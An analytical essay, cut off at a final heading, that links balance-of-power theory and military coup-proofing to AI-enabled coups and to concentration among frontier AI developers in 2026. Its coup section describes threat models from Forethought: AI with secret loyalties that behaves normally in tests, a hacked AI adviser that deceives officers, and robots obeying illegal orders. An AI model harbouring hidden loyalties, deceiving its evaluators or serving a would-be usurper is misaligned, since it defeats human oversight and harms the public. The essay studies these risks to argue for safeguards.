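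Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books on balance-of-power theory and concluded that balance is not the natural tendency of international politics. In a post about the review for the blog Duck of Minerva, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), he wrote that a weak version of the theory could be preserved by separating the pressures on states from predictions about the whole system. In that version, states often try to balance, but a balance may not result. Walt (2026), in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, needs only this weak version to argue that nobody should be surprised at how the world is reacting to Donald Trump's threats.

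### Warning signs

The failures in China and the Mediterranean suggest several signs to look for in other contests between factions:

- The weaker factions spend much of their strength on fighting one another, and the leader advances while they are busy.
- They disagree about who the main threat is, or combine against a rival of the faction that is rising fastest.
- The leader expands in steps that each seem too small to justify a costly response.
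- Weaker factions keep accepting separate deals, even after the leader has broken earlier ones.
- The leader can influence who holds important posts inside rival factions.
- The leader can quickly put what it gains to use, so each gain makes the next one easier.
- The losers cannot recover between rounds, or cannot copy the leader's methods.
- The leader no longer needs allies who could desert it.
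- The weaker factions depend on an outside protector whom they could not resist if it turned on them.

Some of these signs are common even where balancing eventually works. Napoleon's opponents also quarrelled, misjudged him and made separate deals, but they could rebuild their armies and he still depended on allies. The more worrying signs are that the leader's gains are compounding and that the losers cannot recover, because the other factions may then not get another chance to correct their mistakes.

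## Divided armed forces as a protection against coups, and what AI changes

In the systems of states covered so far, any balance arose without anyone designing it, but a ruler can also create one on purpose. A national army usually has more force than the rest of the country, so its officers could take over the government if enough of them acted together. Many rulers guard against this by keeping several armed forces under separate command, so that none can seize the state alone. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Ülgül and Demir, who study Turkey, describe it as balance-of-power thinking applied inside a state.

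A coup is an illegal attempt by people within the state to seize executive power by force or the threat of it. Nearly half of all attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of a 2020 book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin.

### How a second army protects a ruler

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) studies how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected their regimes from coups. Officers in Arab states attempted 55 coups between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half succeeded. These three regimes nevertheless lasted for decades, even after military defeats. They gave key posts to relatives and members of trusted groups, built a second army, and ran several security agencies that watched the army and one another. They also trained their regular officers well and funded all these measures.

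The second army has to be loyal, close to the capital and strong enough to fight any units that might move against the government, but it doesn't have to match the regular army in size or be able to win a civil war. It needs tanks and other heavy weapons so that plotters take it seriously, and it should report to the ruler through its own chain of command.

Quinlivan thinks training regular officers makes them more cautious about attempting a coup. A skilled officer will want enough troops to defeat the second army, so he has to recruit more units, and anyone he approaches might inform on him. If each officer has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the plot, a plotter who approaches ten has a 60 per cent chance of staying undetected. If he approaches thirty, the chance falls to 21 per cent.

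Rulers also need a second army because they don't have enough people they trust. Syria's ruling family belonged to the Alawites, a religious minority of about 12 per cent of the population. Quinlivan calculates that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, those forces would have had 13.7 members for every 1,000 inhabitants. Keeping order by force during an internal conflict can take 20 per 1,000. A loyal second army lets the ruler recruit a larger regular army from people he trusts less.

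### Syria and the danger from the ruler's own guards

Syria had three successful coups in 1949, and more followed before Hafez al-Asad took power in November 1970. He put his brother Rifaat in command of a new force, the Defense Companies, which guarded airfields and important government buildings in and around Damascus. He also had a Republican Guard and Special Forces, and he stationed the army's 3rd Armoured Division near the capital under officers close to him.

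By 1982 the Defense Companies had four brigades and priority for the newest tanks. Asad fell seriously ill in late 1983 and began to suspect that Rifaat, who commanded the largest force in Damascus, wanted to replace him. On the night of 26 February 1984 the Special Forces and the Republican Guard deployed in the city, and parts of the 3rd Armoured Division reinforced them. Rifaat sent his troops into Damascus in force on 30 March. During the standoff, the leaders of one Alawite group reportedly told their followers to leave the Defense Companies.

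The crisis ended when the brothers met and Rifaat accepted Hafez's authority. Rifaat went into exile, and Hafez reduced the Defense Companies to a regular army division, cut their pay to the army's level and transferred some of their soldiers to the two forces that had opposed them.

The force that threatened Asad was the one he had created to protect himself. If it had been his only counterweight to the army, he would have had little except the army itself to stop it with. As in the models with three states, his other forces could outweigh the strongest by combining. Asad was also still well enough to order them to act together, whereas coalitions of states usually have no one who can do that.

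Iraq's Republican Guard grew from one brigade to 28 during the war with Iran in the 1980s, so Saddam Hussein could no longer fill it with men from his home town. After the Gulf War of 1991 he added a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect himself against the Republican Guard.

These arrangements made both countries weaker in war. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Syria gave most of its new T-62 tanks to units it kept in reserve, while Egypt gave its own to the units that would lead its attack. Iraq's chief of staff said he did not know in advance that the Republican Guard would invade Kuwait in 1990. But neither regime fell to a coup. A US-led invasion removed Saddam in 2003, and rebels overthrew Asad's son in December 2024.

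### How well counterbalancing works

Quinlivan's three regimes had all survived, so we can't tell from them how often counterbalancing fails. De Bruin collected data on both outcomes. *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin 2021) introduces a dataset of state security forces from 1960 to 2010. It covers 110 countries and draws on more than 2,200 sources (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). It records who supervises each force, who serves in it, what equipment it has and where the government stations it. De Bruin uses these details to judge which forces could act as counterweights to the army. For example, a presidential guard under the army's command would not count.

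De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the military with other armed forces. But these rulers do not face fewer attempts, and the odds of an attempt rise in the year after a ruler creates a new force.

Creating a new force can provoke a coup, as it did in Ghana. President Kwame Nkrumah asked parliament to approve a militia separate from the army, and there were rumours that he would enlarge his presidential guard again. De Bruin recounts in The Page 99 Test's *Erica De Bruin's How to Prevent Coups* (2020) that officers concluded he meant to replace them. They overthrew him in February 1966.

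The type of force seems to matter. The risk of a coup attempt rises after a ruler creates a popular militia or an intelligence service, but De Bruin found no significant increase after the creation of a presidential guard or militarised police force. Her case studies partly fit this pattern, in that the rulers of Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and survived, while Mali's president built up a militia and lost power. Timing may also matter, and *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) treats it as essential to success.

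De Bruin acknowledges that new forces may not be causing the rise in coup attempts, since rulers who already expect a coup are more likely to create a new force. A later paper on measurement, also called *Coup-proofing*, notes that the estimated effect of counterbalancing varies with the type of force, the data and the stage of the coup. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* finds that protective measures in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 gave rulers more time but left the overall risk of a coup high.

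A ruler's risk of losing power to a coup depends on both the number of attempts and their chance of success. If counterbalancing cuts an attempt's chance of success from 50 to 30 per cent, but the chance of an attempt in a given year rises from 6 to 10 per cent, the ruler's yearly risk stays at 3 per cent. De Bruin's results therefore support counterbalancing more as a way to defeat coups than as a way to deter them. This casts some doubt on the last step of the balancing argument, in which a faction holds back because it foresees resistance.

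A failed coup can also do more damage when several armed forces exist. De Bruin found that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but that an armed counterweight makes civil war more likely. In the Dominican Republic, a coup in 1963 was bloodless, but one in 1965 turned into a civil war.

Counterbalancing protects whoever is in power, which may be bad for everyone else. During the uprisings that followed Iraq's defeat in 1991, loyal military and security units kept Baghdad quiet and crushed the rebels elsewhere. Quinlivan adds that members of Iraq's security services had taken part in so many abuses that they could not safely change sides. De Bruin cites research showing that measures to prevent coups can give security forces incentives to repress civilians. However, in *Secret police organizations and state repression*, Mehrl and Choulis (2023) call the evidence mixed on whether separate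 security forces increase repression.

### Why plotters need other people to comply

Coup plotters are usually few, and they succeed only if most of the state goes along with them. The strategist Edward Luttwak, whose handbook on coups Quinlivan discusses, describes a small group that seizes power quickly and then wins rapid acceptance from the rest of the government and the population. The plotters only need most officers not to fight them.

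A coup is a coordination problem because each officer's choice depends on what he expects the others to do. The political scientist Naunihal Singh analysed coups this way in *Seizing Power* (2014). For example, suppose an officer values the possible outcomes as follows.

| | The coup succeeds | The coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| A regular officer supports it | 1 | −4 |
| A regular officer refuses | −1 | 0 |
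| An officer of a rival force supports it | −1 | −4 |
| An officer of a rival force refuses | −1 | 0 |

The regular officer gains from backing the winning side but loses a lot from backing the losing side. With these numbers, he should support the coup if he thinks its chance of success is above two thirds. Officers' interests are the same either way, but the coup succeeds if most of them expect it to, because they comply, and fails if they doubt it, because they refuse. Plotters therefore try to make success look certain, for example by announcing that they have already taken power.

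The officer of the rival force expects the new rulers to disband his unit, since it could threaten them later. He would gain nothing from supporting the coup if it succeeded and lose a great deal if it failed, so he should refuse however likely success seems. The plotters could promise to keep his unit, but he has little reason to believe them. The same lack of trust breaks up coalitions in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues.

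Separate forces could also hinder a coup because their commanders rarely meet and can't easily plan together. De Bruin compared the two explanations in sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, and found that the incentive to resist mattered much more than the difficulty of coordinating. To protect against a coup, a divided army therefore needs at least one unit that has something to lose if the coup succeeds.

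### How AI could remove the need for other people

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could allow a very small group, or just one person, to stage a coup without winning over anyone else, even in an established democracy. They are concerned with AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies or government AI projects.

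One danger is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader, meaning it follows that person's orders even when they are illegal. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he could demand that military AI obey him. In one of the paper's scenarios, officials buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. They deploy the robots quickly because of tension with a rival country. The robots then carry out some illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

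Such machines would also remove the limit that Quinlivan calculated for the Alawites, because a ruler would no longer need a large family, tribe or religious group to staff a loyal army.

A second danger is that the head of an AI company could tell the AI systems that do its research to build a secret loyalty to him into the next model. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, some of which might later design or run military systems. They would behave normally in tests and act on the loyalty only when he gave the order. Researchers have already trained models to hide their real goals until they can act on them, though in April 2025 Davidson and his co-authors considered such deception basic and easy to discover.

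The third danger is that a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. They might use it to hack into military robots, or to design and build a private army of drones in secret. They could also use it to solve the coordination problem. In another scenario, most officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. The plotters hack it and use it to tell all the officers at once that the coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. In the example above, this could raise every regular officer's estimate above two thirds even though the plotters have almost no support.

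A plotter may not need to automate the whole army. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when other forces stayed out. But if only part of the army is automated, he still depends on how the human units respond. Robots that never desert would make the coup look more likely to succeed, so regular officers might give in sooner. Officers who expected to lose their positions would still have reason to resist. The plotter can ignore other people only if his machines could defeat everyone who might fight them.

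The argument also depends on armed forces deploying such machines before settling whom the machines should obey. Davidson and his co-authors expect armies to be cautious but think that competition between countries will push them to hurry. Iraq and Syria are some evidence against this, because their rulers accepted weaker armies to protect themselves from coups. But those rulers might have been less careful if the new weapons had obeyed only them.

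### Buying from several suppliers

To guard against secret loyalties, Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that no single supplier could gain enough force for a coup by tampering with its systems. If the suppliers all used AI from the same developer to design their products, that developer could compromise all of them. AI systems from different developers could also monitor one another.

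The evidence on counterbalancing partly supports using more than one AI supplier. Coups fail more often when a separate force can resist, and AI systems from an honest supplier might resist one. But Quinlivan's account suggests that these systems would need weapons, a position near the capital and their own chain of command. If robots from two suppliers all take orders from the same general, having two suppliers would protect against a dishonest supplier but not against a coup by the general.

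Forethought also recommends that no one person command enough military AI to stage a coup. Lower-ranking officers could each control a small group of machines, or large operations could require approval from several people. These measures divide command, so they are closer to counterbalancing than buying military AI from several suppliers is.

The number of suppliers matters too. If there are two equal suppliers and one secretly controls its machines, the plotters have half the robots. With four, they have a quarter, but they could still match the loyal robots in number if only a third of those responded in time. This assumes that the suppliers are independent in practice.

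De Bruin's main explanation for why coups fail is hard to apply to machines. A human guard resists a coup partly because he expects to lose his job, status or life if it succeeds. A robot may have no such interest, so its designers would have to train it to resist unlawful orders. Such training could be more reliable than self-interest if it works, but the historical evidence can't show whether it will.

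The evidence on new forces suggests that a plan to replace soldiers with robots could provoke a coup, even with many robot suppliers, if officers sometimes stage coups because a ruler seems about to replace them. The danger might be greatest early on, when officers still have enough troops to act but expect to lose them soon.

Using several suppliers also has drawbacks in wartime. Separate systems may coordinate badly, as separate armies did in Iraq, and some will be worse than the best one available. In the scenario with the hacked adviser, the armed forces had several suppliers, but most officers chose the same system because it was the most capable.

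### Sharing access to capable AI

To prevent exclusive access, Forethought recommends sharing the most capable AI with several bodies. How widely depends on what the AI can do.

| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Weapons research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing its use |
| Hacking | At first, those who secure critical systems, especially in AI projects and the armed forces |
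| AI research | Employees of the AI project and outside auditors |
| Strategy | The public where possible, otherwise staff, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

Ideally, the outside bodies would have as good access to AI as the head of state and the project's executives. They could then use it to look for hidden loyalties, repair weaknesses in military systems and detect plots that less capable AI might miss.

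Counterbalancing offers less support for this remedy, because a legislator with an excellent AI adviser still has no armed force to stop a coup. The closest parallel is a ruler's use of several security agencies. In 1973 Nazim Kzar, Iraq's only security chief, almost succeeded in a coup despite poor organisation and little political support. The regime then created more agencies so that they could watch one another. This suggests that relying on a single watchdog is dangerous, but it is only one case. De Bruin also found that new intelligence services were followed by more coup attempts.

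The security agencies in Iraq and Syria also answered to the ruler, so they offered no protection against him. De Bruin says her book covers traditional military coups and not self-coups, in which a sitting leader illegally seizes more power. It also concentrates on countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has. Her results are therefore most relevant to plots by generals, and perhaps by company executives who gain control of military systems. They have little relevance to a president who uses AI to escape the limits on his office. Sharing access with the legislature and opposition parties might help against such a president, but the argument for it is based on the general value of checks and balances.

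One objection is that sharing dangerous AI more widely makes it easier for terrorists or hostile governments to obtain it. Keeping it in one project might also improve security and reduce the pressure to race. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept these risks but reply that there are many options between giving access to one person and giving it to everyone. Several trusted bodies could use a dangerous system while others monitor them, and most capabilities are safe enough to make public.

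Simple arithmetic supports the middle course. A single careless body can leak a dangerous system, but a plot goes unreported only if all of them miss it or keep quiet. Suppose that each body, independently of the others, has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the system and a 30 per cent chance of failing to report a plot.

| Bodies with access | Chance of at least one leak | Chance that nobody reports a plot |
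|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 3 | 6% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 18% | Less than 0.001% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few bodies, while the risk of a leak grows with each one added. The best number of bodies depends on how harmful a leak would be, and the benefit shrinks if they tend to make the same mistakes. Someone must also be able to act on a report of a plot, or the plot may still succeed.

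Rulers have a reason to keep their guards, but these remedies would restrain the heads of state and executives who might later want to remove them. Davidson and his co-authors think that some, such as conditions in a contract between a government and an AI company, would be hard for one person to remove. They also argue that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and that even powerful leaders should support protections now because they do not know who will be able to seize power later. This last argument is persuasive while no one has a clear advantage, but a president or executive who already expects to control the most capable AI has much less reason to accept it.

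## How many, how close and how independent the leading AI developers are

A president or an executive can expect sole control of the most capable AI only if rival developers are few, far behind or easy to disable all at once. In late 2026, five American companies train the best models or ones close to them, and several Chinese companies are some months behind.

### How many there are

The five developers are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their closest followers include the Chinese companies Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which publish open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run it on their own computers.

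A simple count gives the smallest developer as much weight as the largest. The effective number of factions corrects for this. It is 1 divided by the sum of *s*² over all factions, where *s* is each faction's share. Five equal factions score 5, but if one of the five holds 96 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the score is about 1.1. Civil war researchers use the same sum to measure fractionalization.

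The table compares developers' computing capacity, which they need to train models, run experiments and serve customers. It uses estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, measures capacity in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip.

| Developer | Capacity (thousands of H100s) | Share | Share squared |
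|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 0.284 | 0.0809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 0.258 | 0.0668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 0.194 | 0.0377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 0.163 | 0.0264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 0.100 | 0.0101 |
| Total | 6,127 | 1 | 0.2219 |

Dividing 1 by 0.2219 gives an effective number of 4.5 developers, so capacity is spread almost as widely as it would be among five equal developers. OpenAI, with 28 per cent of the capacity, would have to grow to more than two and a half times its size to exceed the other four combined, even if they did not grow.

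Epoch AI is least sure about Google DeepMind, because Google doesn't say exactly how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other businesses. DeepMind's true figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million. At the top of that range it would lead with 36 per cent, and the effective number would be 4.1.

The shares have probably shifted since then. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. If capacity grows in step with spending, Anthropic will end 2026 with about 91 per cent of OpenAI's capacity, up from 68 per cent a year earlier.

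Revenue is much more concentrated. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*) and OpenAI took in $10 billion (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*). Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue was 0.627 and OpenAI's was 0.373. The squares of these shares add up to 0.532, and dividing 1 by that sum gives an effective number of 1.9 developers.

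Adding other developers changes the effective number only a little. The six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as Anthropic and OpenAI do. If they split that equally, the effective number rises to 2.3. Google and Meta are harder to include because their income from AI is mixed with income from advertising and other products. But even if Google's models earned as much as OpenAI's, the effective number for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would be only 2.8.

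Much of Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI comes from a difference in accounting. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) explains that Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only the part it receives. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

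Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites a report that Anthropic splits its gross margin on cloud sales about evenly with the cloud companies. That would leave Anthropic with roughly 20 to 40 per cent of the price. If it counted only that share, and cloud sales were still 48 per cent of its revenue, its third-quarter revenue would have been between $10 billion and $12 billion, close to OpenAI's.

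Capacity is a better guide than revenue to how many developers could resist a leader. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their other businesses, so low AI sales would not force them out. Revenue is a more useful measure for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no other large business to fund their AI work.

### How far apart they are

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by how long ago a closed model first performed as well as the best open-weight model does now. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives several such estimates, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports another by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

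| Ability | Lag behind the best closed models | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Hacking and other cyber tasks | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking and other cyber tasks | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 | AISI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

The gap in cyber skills seems to be closing, but the gap in general capability may not be. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the general lag at around three months, and its later estimate was slightly longer.

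Experts have underestimated how quickly Chinese developers would catch up. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese developer Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei and many others had not expected a Chinese model to come so close for at least another six months. His estimate for cyber capabilities may still have been about right, since Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in October.

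Among the closed developers, the gap looks much larger on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A score twice as high may reflect only a short lead. The best score was 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, so the record has doubled about every three months. At that pace, Fable 5.2 is about three months ahead. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also scored about 21 per cent, so Anthropic doubled the score between two of its own models. OpenAI's strongest public model is now GPT-6.2 Astra, which may have narrowed the gap.

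The size of a lead therefore depends on how it is measured. A customer who needs freelance work done will care that one agent succeeds twice as often as another. A rival trying to catch up will care more about the lead in months, and even three months could be a long time if the leader uses them to speed up its own research.

Public tests also leave out models that developers keep for their own use. For example, Anthropic used an internal Claude model for the cryptography results it published on 30 November 2026, as The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Google DeepMind used an internal version of Gemini 4 for mathematical results it posted two days later.

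The true gap between two developers' models is the gap between their public releases, plus the time the leader holds its models back, minus the time the follower does. If the public gap is four months, and the leader holds models back for five months and the follower for one, the true gap is eight months. If both hold them back equally long, the public gap is accurate. A developer that wanted to dominate would have a reason to release its models late, because its rivals would then underestimate it. That would undermine the protection that many factions provide, which depends on others noticing a bid for dominance.

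A small gap helps prevent domination but gives defenders less time to prepare. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. A developer cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them.

Open weights also give many organisations access to AI that is only months old, but most of those organisations can't run it on a large scale. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A small country or company that downloads a model still has to buy or rent the chips to run many copies of it.

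### How independent they are

Two of the five developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent almost all of the hardware they use from cloud companies, some of which develop rival models. The table shows the main links in 2025 and 2026.

| Developer | Source of computing capacity | Main chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | Google, SpaceX | Google, Nvidia |
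| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, SpaceX, CoreWeave | Amazon, Google, Nvidia |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta, with deals to rent from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius | Nvidia, AMD |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | Nvidia |

Anthropic has the most links to direct rivals. When it first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, Amazon and Google together owned about 28 per cent of it. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that both companies rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell AI of their own. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives Google's stake as 13.7 per cent and Amazon's as 14.7 per cent, and notes that Amazon could raise its stake to 23.8 per cent by converting its remaining loans into shares.

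Several of Anthropic's suppliers, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft, agreed to buy its shares at the same time. Microsoft has also invested billions in OpenAI. Anthropic in turn has committed to large future purchases from its suppliers, including at least $110 billion of Amazon's cloud services by April 2036. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

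The effective number falls quickly if linked developers count as one. Counting two developers with shares *a* and *b* as one raises the sum of squared shares by 2*ab*. For Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the increase is 2 × 0.258 × 0.194, or about 0.100, which raises the sum from 0.222 to 0.322 and lowers the effective number to 3.1. The table extends the calculation to other links.

| Developers counted as one | Their combined share | Effective number |
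|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.5 |
| Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 45% | 3.1 |
| Google DeepMind, Anthropic and SpaceXAI | 55% | 2.4 |
| All except OpenAI | 72% | 1.7 |
| All five | 100% | 1 |

SpaceXAI joins the group in the third row because SpaceX rents capacity to Google and Anthropic. Meta joins in the fourth row because it has a deal to rent capacity from Google. CoreWeave connects OpenAI to the rest because it supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic and has a contract with Meta.

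The lower rows greatly overstate the effect of these links, because two customers of the same cloud company don't act as one. Even Google's stake in Anthropic gives Google little control. Google's shares generally carry no votes, and a company controlled by Anthropic's founders has 50.1 per cent of the voting power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

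Google's stake in Anthropic gives it less reason to resist Anthropic, but Google remains mostly a rival. If Anthropic took $1 billion of profit from Google, Google would get back about $137 million through its shares and still lose about $863 million. Counting the link as 13.7 per cent of a full merger adds only 0.014 to the sum of squares and lowers the effective number of developers to 4.2.

Amazon may be less likely to resist if Anthropic pulls ahead, because Amazon's own models are not among the leaders. It also makes money from Anthropic by owning shares in it, renting it computing power and selling access to its models. Schweller's objection to balancing theory applies here, since a company that expects to share in the leader's gains has a reason to help it.

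Google could also affect Anthropic by withholding chips or money. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Google could use this power to check an attempt by Anthropic to dominate, or to support its own attempt. At the end of 2025, Google owned chips equivalent to about 5 million H100s, roughly three times what DeepMind used. Anthropic has reduced its dependence on Google by renting chips from several companies, and it will add AMD's chips in 2027.

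A shared weakness can also make a balanced field unbalanced. If a security flaw forced everyone to switch off their Nvidia chips, OpenAI and SpaceXAI would have almost no computing capacity left. Google DeepMind would keep about three quarters of its capacity if its mix of chips matches that of Google as a whole, and Meta would keep about a fifth. Anthropic would keep at least its Amazon chips, which made up a little under half of its capacity.

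In that case DeepMind would have between 46 and 62 per cent of the remaining capacity, depending on how many of Anthropic's other chips came from Google. The effective number of developers would fall from 4.5 to a little over 2, even though no developer had bought another or trained a better model.

The supply of new chips is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the leading AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. But if TSMC stopped production, every developer would lose new supplies at about the same time, so their relative positions might change little at first. The risk of domination is greater from a supplier that could favour one developer than from one whose failure would hurt them all equally.

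### How the developers respond to one another

The leading developers resist one another in the market. Anthropic's revenue was running at $1 billion a year at the start of 2025, and it overtook OpenAI's in 2026. OpenAI responded with new models and sharp price cuts, and its revenue grew nearly 50 per cent in the third quarter. OpenAI's response resembles internal balancing more than an alliance.

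Such competition limits a leader's profits and market share, but it also pushes every developer to move faster. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. He also says that Anthropic won't slow its most advanced work unless the whole industry does. Each developer may therefore keep the others from dominating while making it harder for any of them to stop and check whether a new model is safe.

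### The dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating a $200 million contract. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted access for "all lawful uses" and said it could not let a private company dictate how it used the technology in an emergency. When the talks failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, according to S&P Global.

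According to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*, the Pentagon wanted to stop all military suppliers from doing business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so a strict ban could have deprived Anthropic of much of its computing capacity as well as its customers. Sharing suppliers with Anthropic gave the government a way to pressure a developer that had refused it.

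In late February, as the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic were collapsing, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. It said the agreement contained similar limits. Some employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but OpenAI itself gained from the dispute. The episode partly resembles Prussia's acceptance of Hanover in 1805, although OpenAI did not side with a government that was attacking it.

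In March the federal judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, but Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington declined to block it in a related case in April. In August Lin ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after declaring it a risk, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports.

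A Pentagon official nevertheless said that the label still applied, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Lin's ruling does not require the Pentagon to use Claude. Anthropic kept its limits, but MeriTalk reports that by June the Pentagon had already completed about two thirds of its move away from the company's technology.

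Having several developers made this easier for the Pentagon. If each developer independently had a 70 per cent chance of refusing a particular request, the chance that all of them would refuse would be 34 per cent with three developers and 17 per cent with five. Having more developers makes it harder for any one of them to dominate, but easier for a government to replace one that refuses to help.

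Developers can restrain a leader who wants to misuse AI by refusing to help, but only if all the capable developers refuse, or if those willing to help are too far behind to be useful. A law that set the same limits for every developer would not depend on their agreement, but legislators would have to support it, and a government might ignore it.

### The restriction of Claude Fable

On 12 June 2026, three months after the Pentagon's designation, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for everyone, though its less powerful models stayed available.

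White House officials had cited a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, to justify restricting Fable. Security leaders headed by Alex Stamos wrote an open letter urging the government to lift the restriction. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* reports that they argued that the same jailbreak worked on other models and that losing Fable would weaken American defenders. Some export-control experts also doubted that the government had the legal authority to impose the restriction.

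Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the broad restriction "highly questionable", according to the law firm Steptoe. This support came from people who used Fable or understood the rules, not from a coalition of rival developers. Rivals could win customers while Fable was unavailable, but the government might later use the same power against them.

Anthropic restored access after about two weeks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce. It's hard to tell how much the public criticism contributed, since Anthropic was also pressing officials in private.

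The order showed that a government can disable a leading model within hours, which is a strong check on a developer. It also showed that all five frontier developers, being American, depend on one government that could give each of them the same order. Counts of companies and suppliers miss this dependence. If developers are grouped by the government that has this power over them, their effective number is 1.

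Chinese open-weight models are an important exception, because a downloaded copy keeps working whatever the American or Chinese government decides. Users who have the chips to run one can keep it as a backup in case a government restricts access to other models, if they can accept a model some months behind the best. American and Chinese developers answer to different governments, but each government could still control how its own companies use their most advanced unreleased models.

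### California's suit against OpenAI

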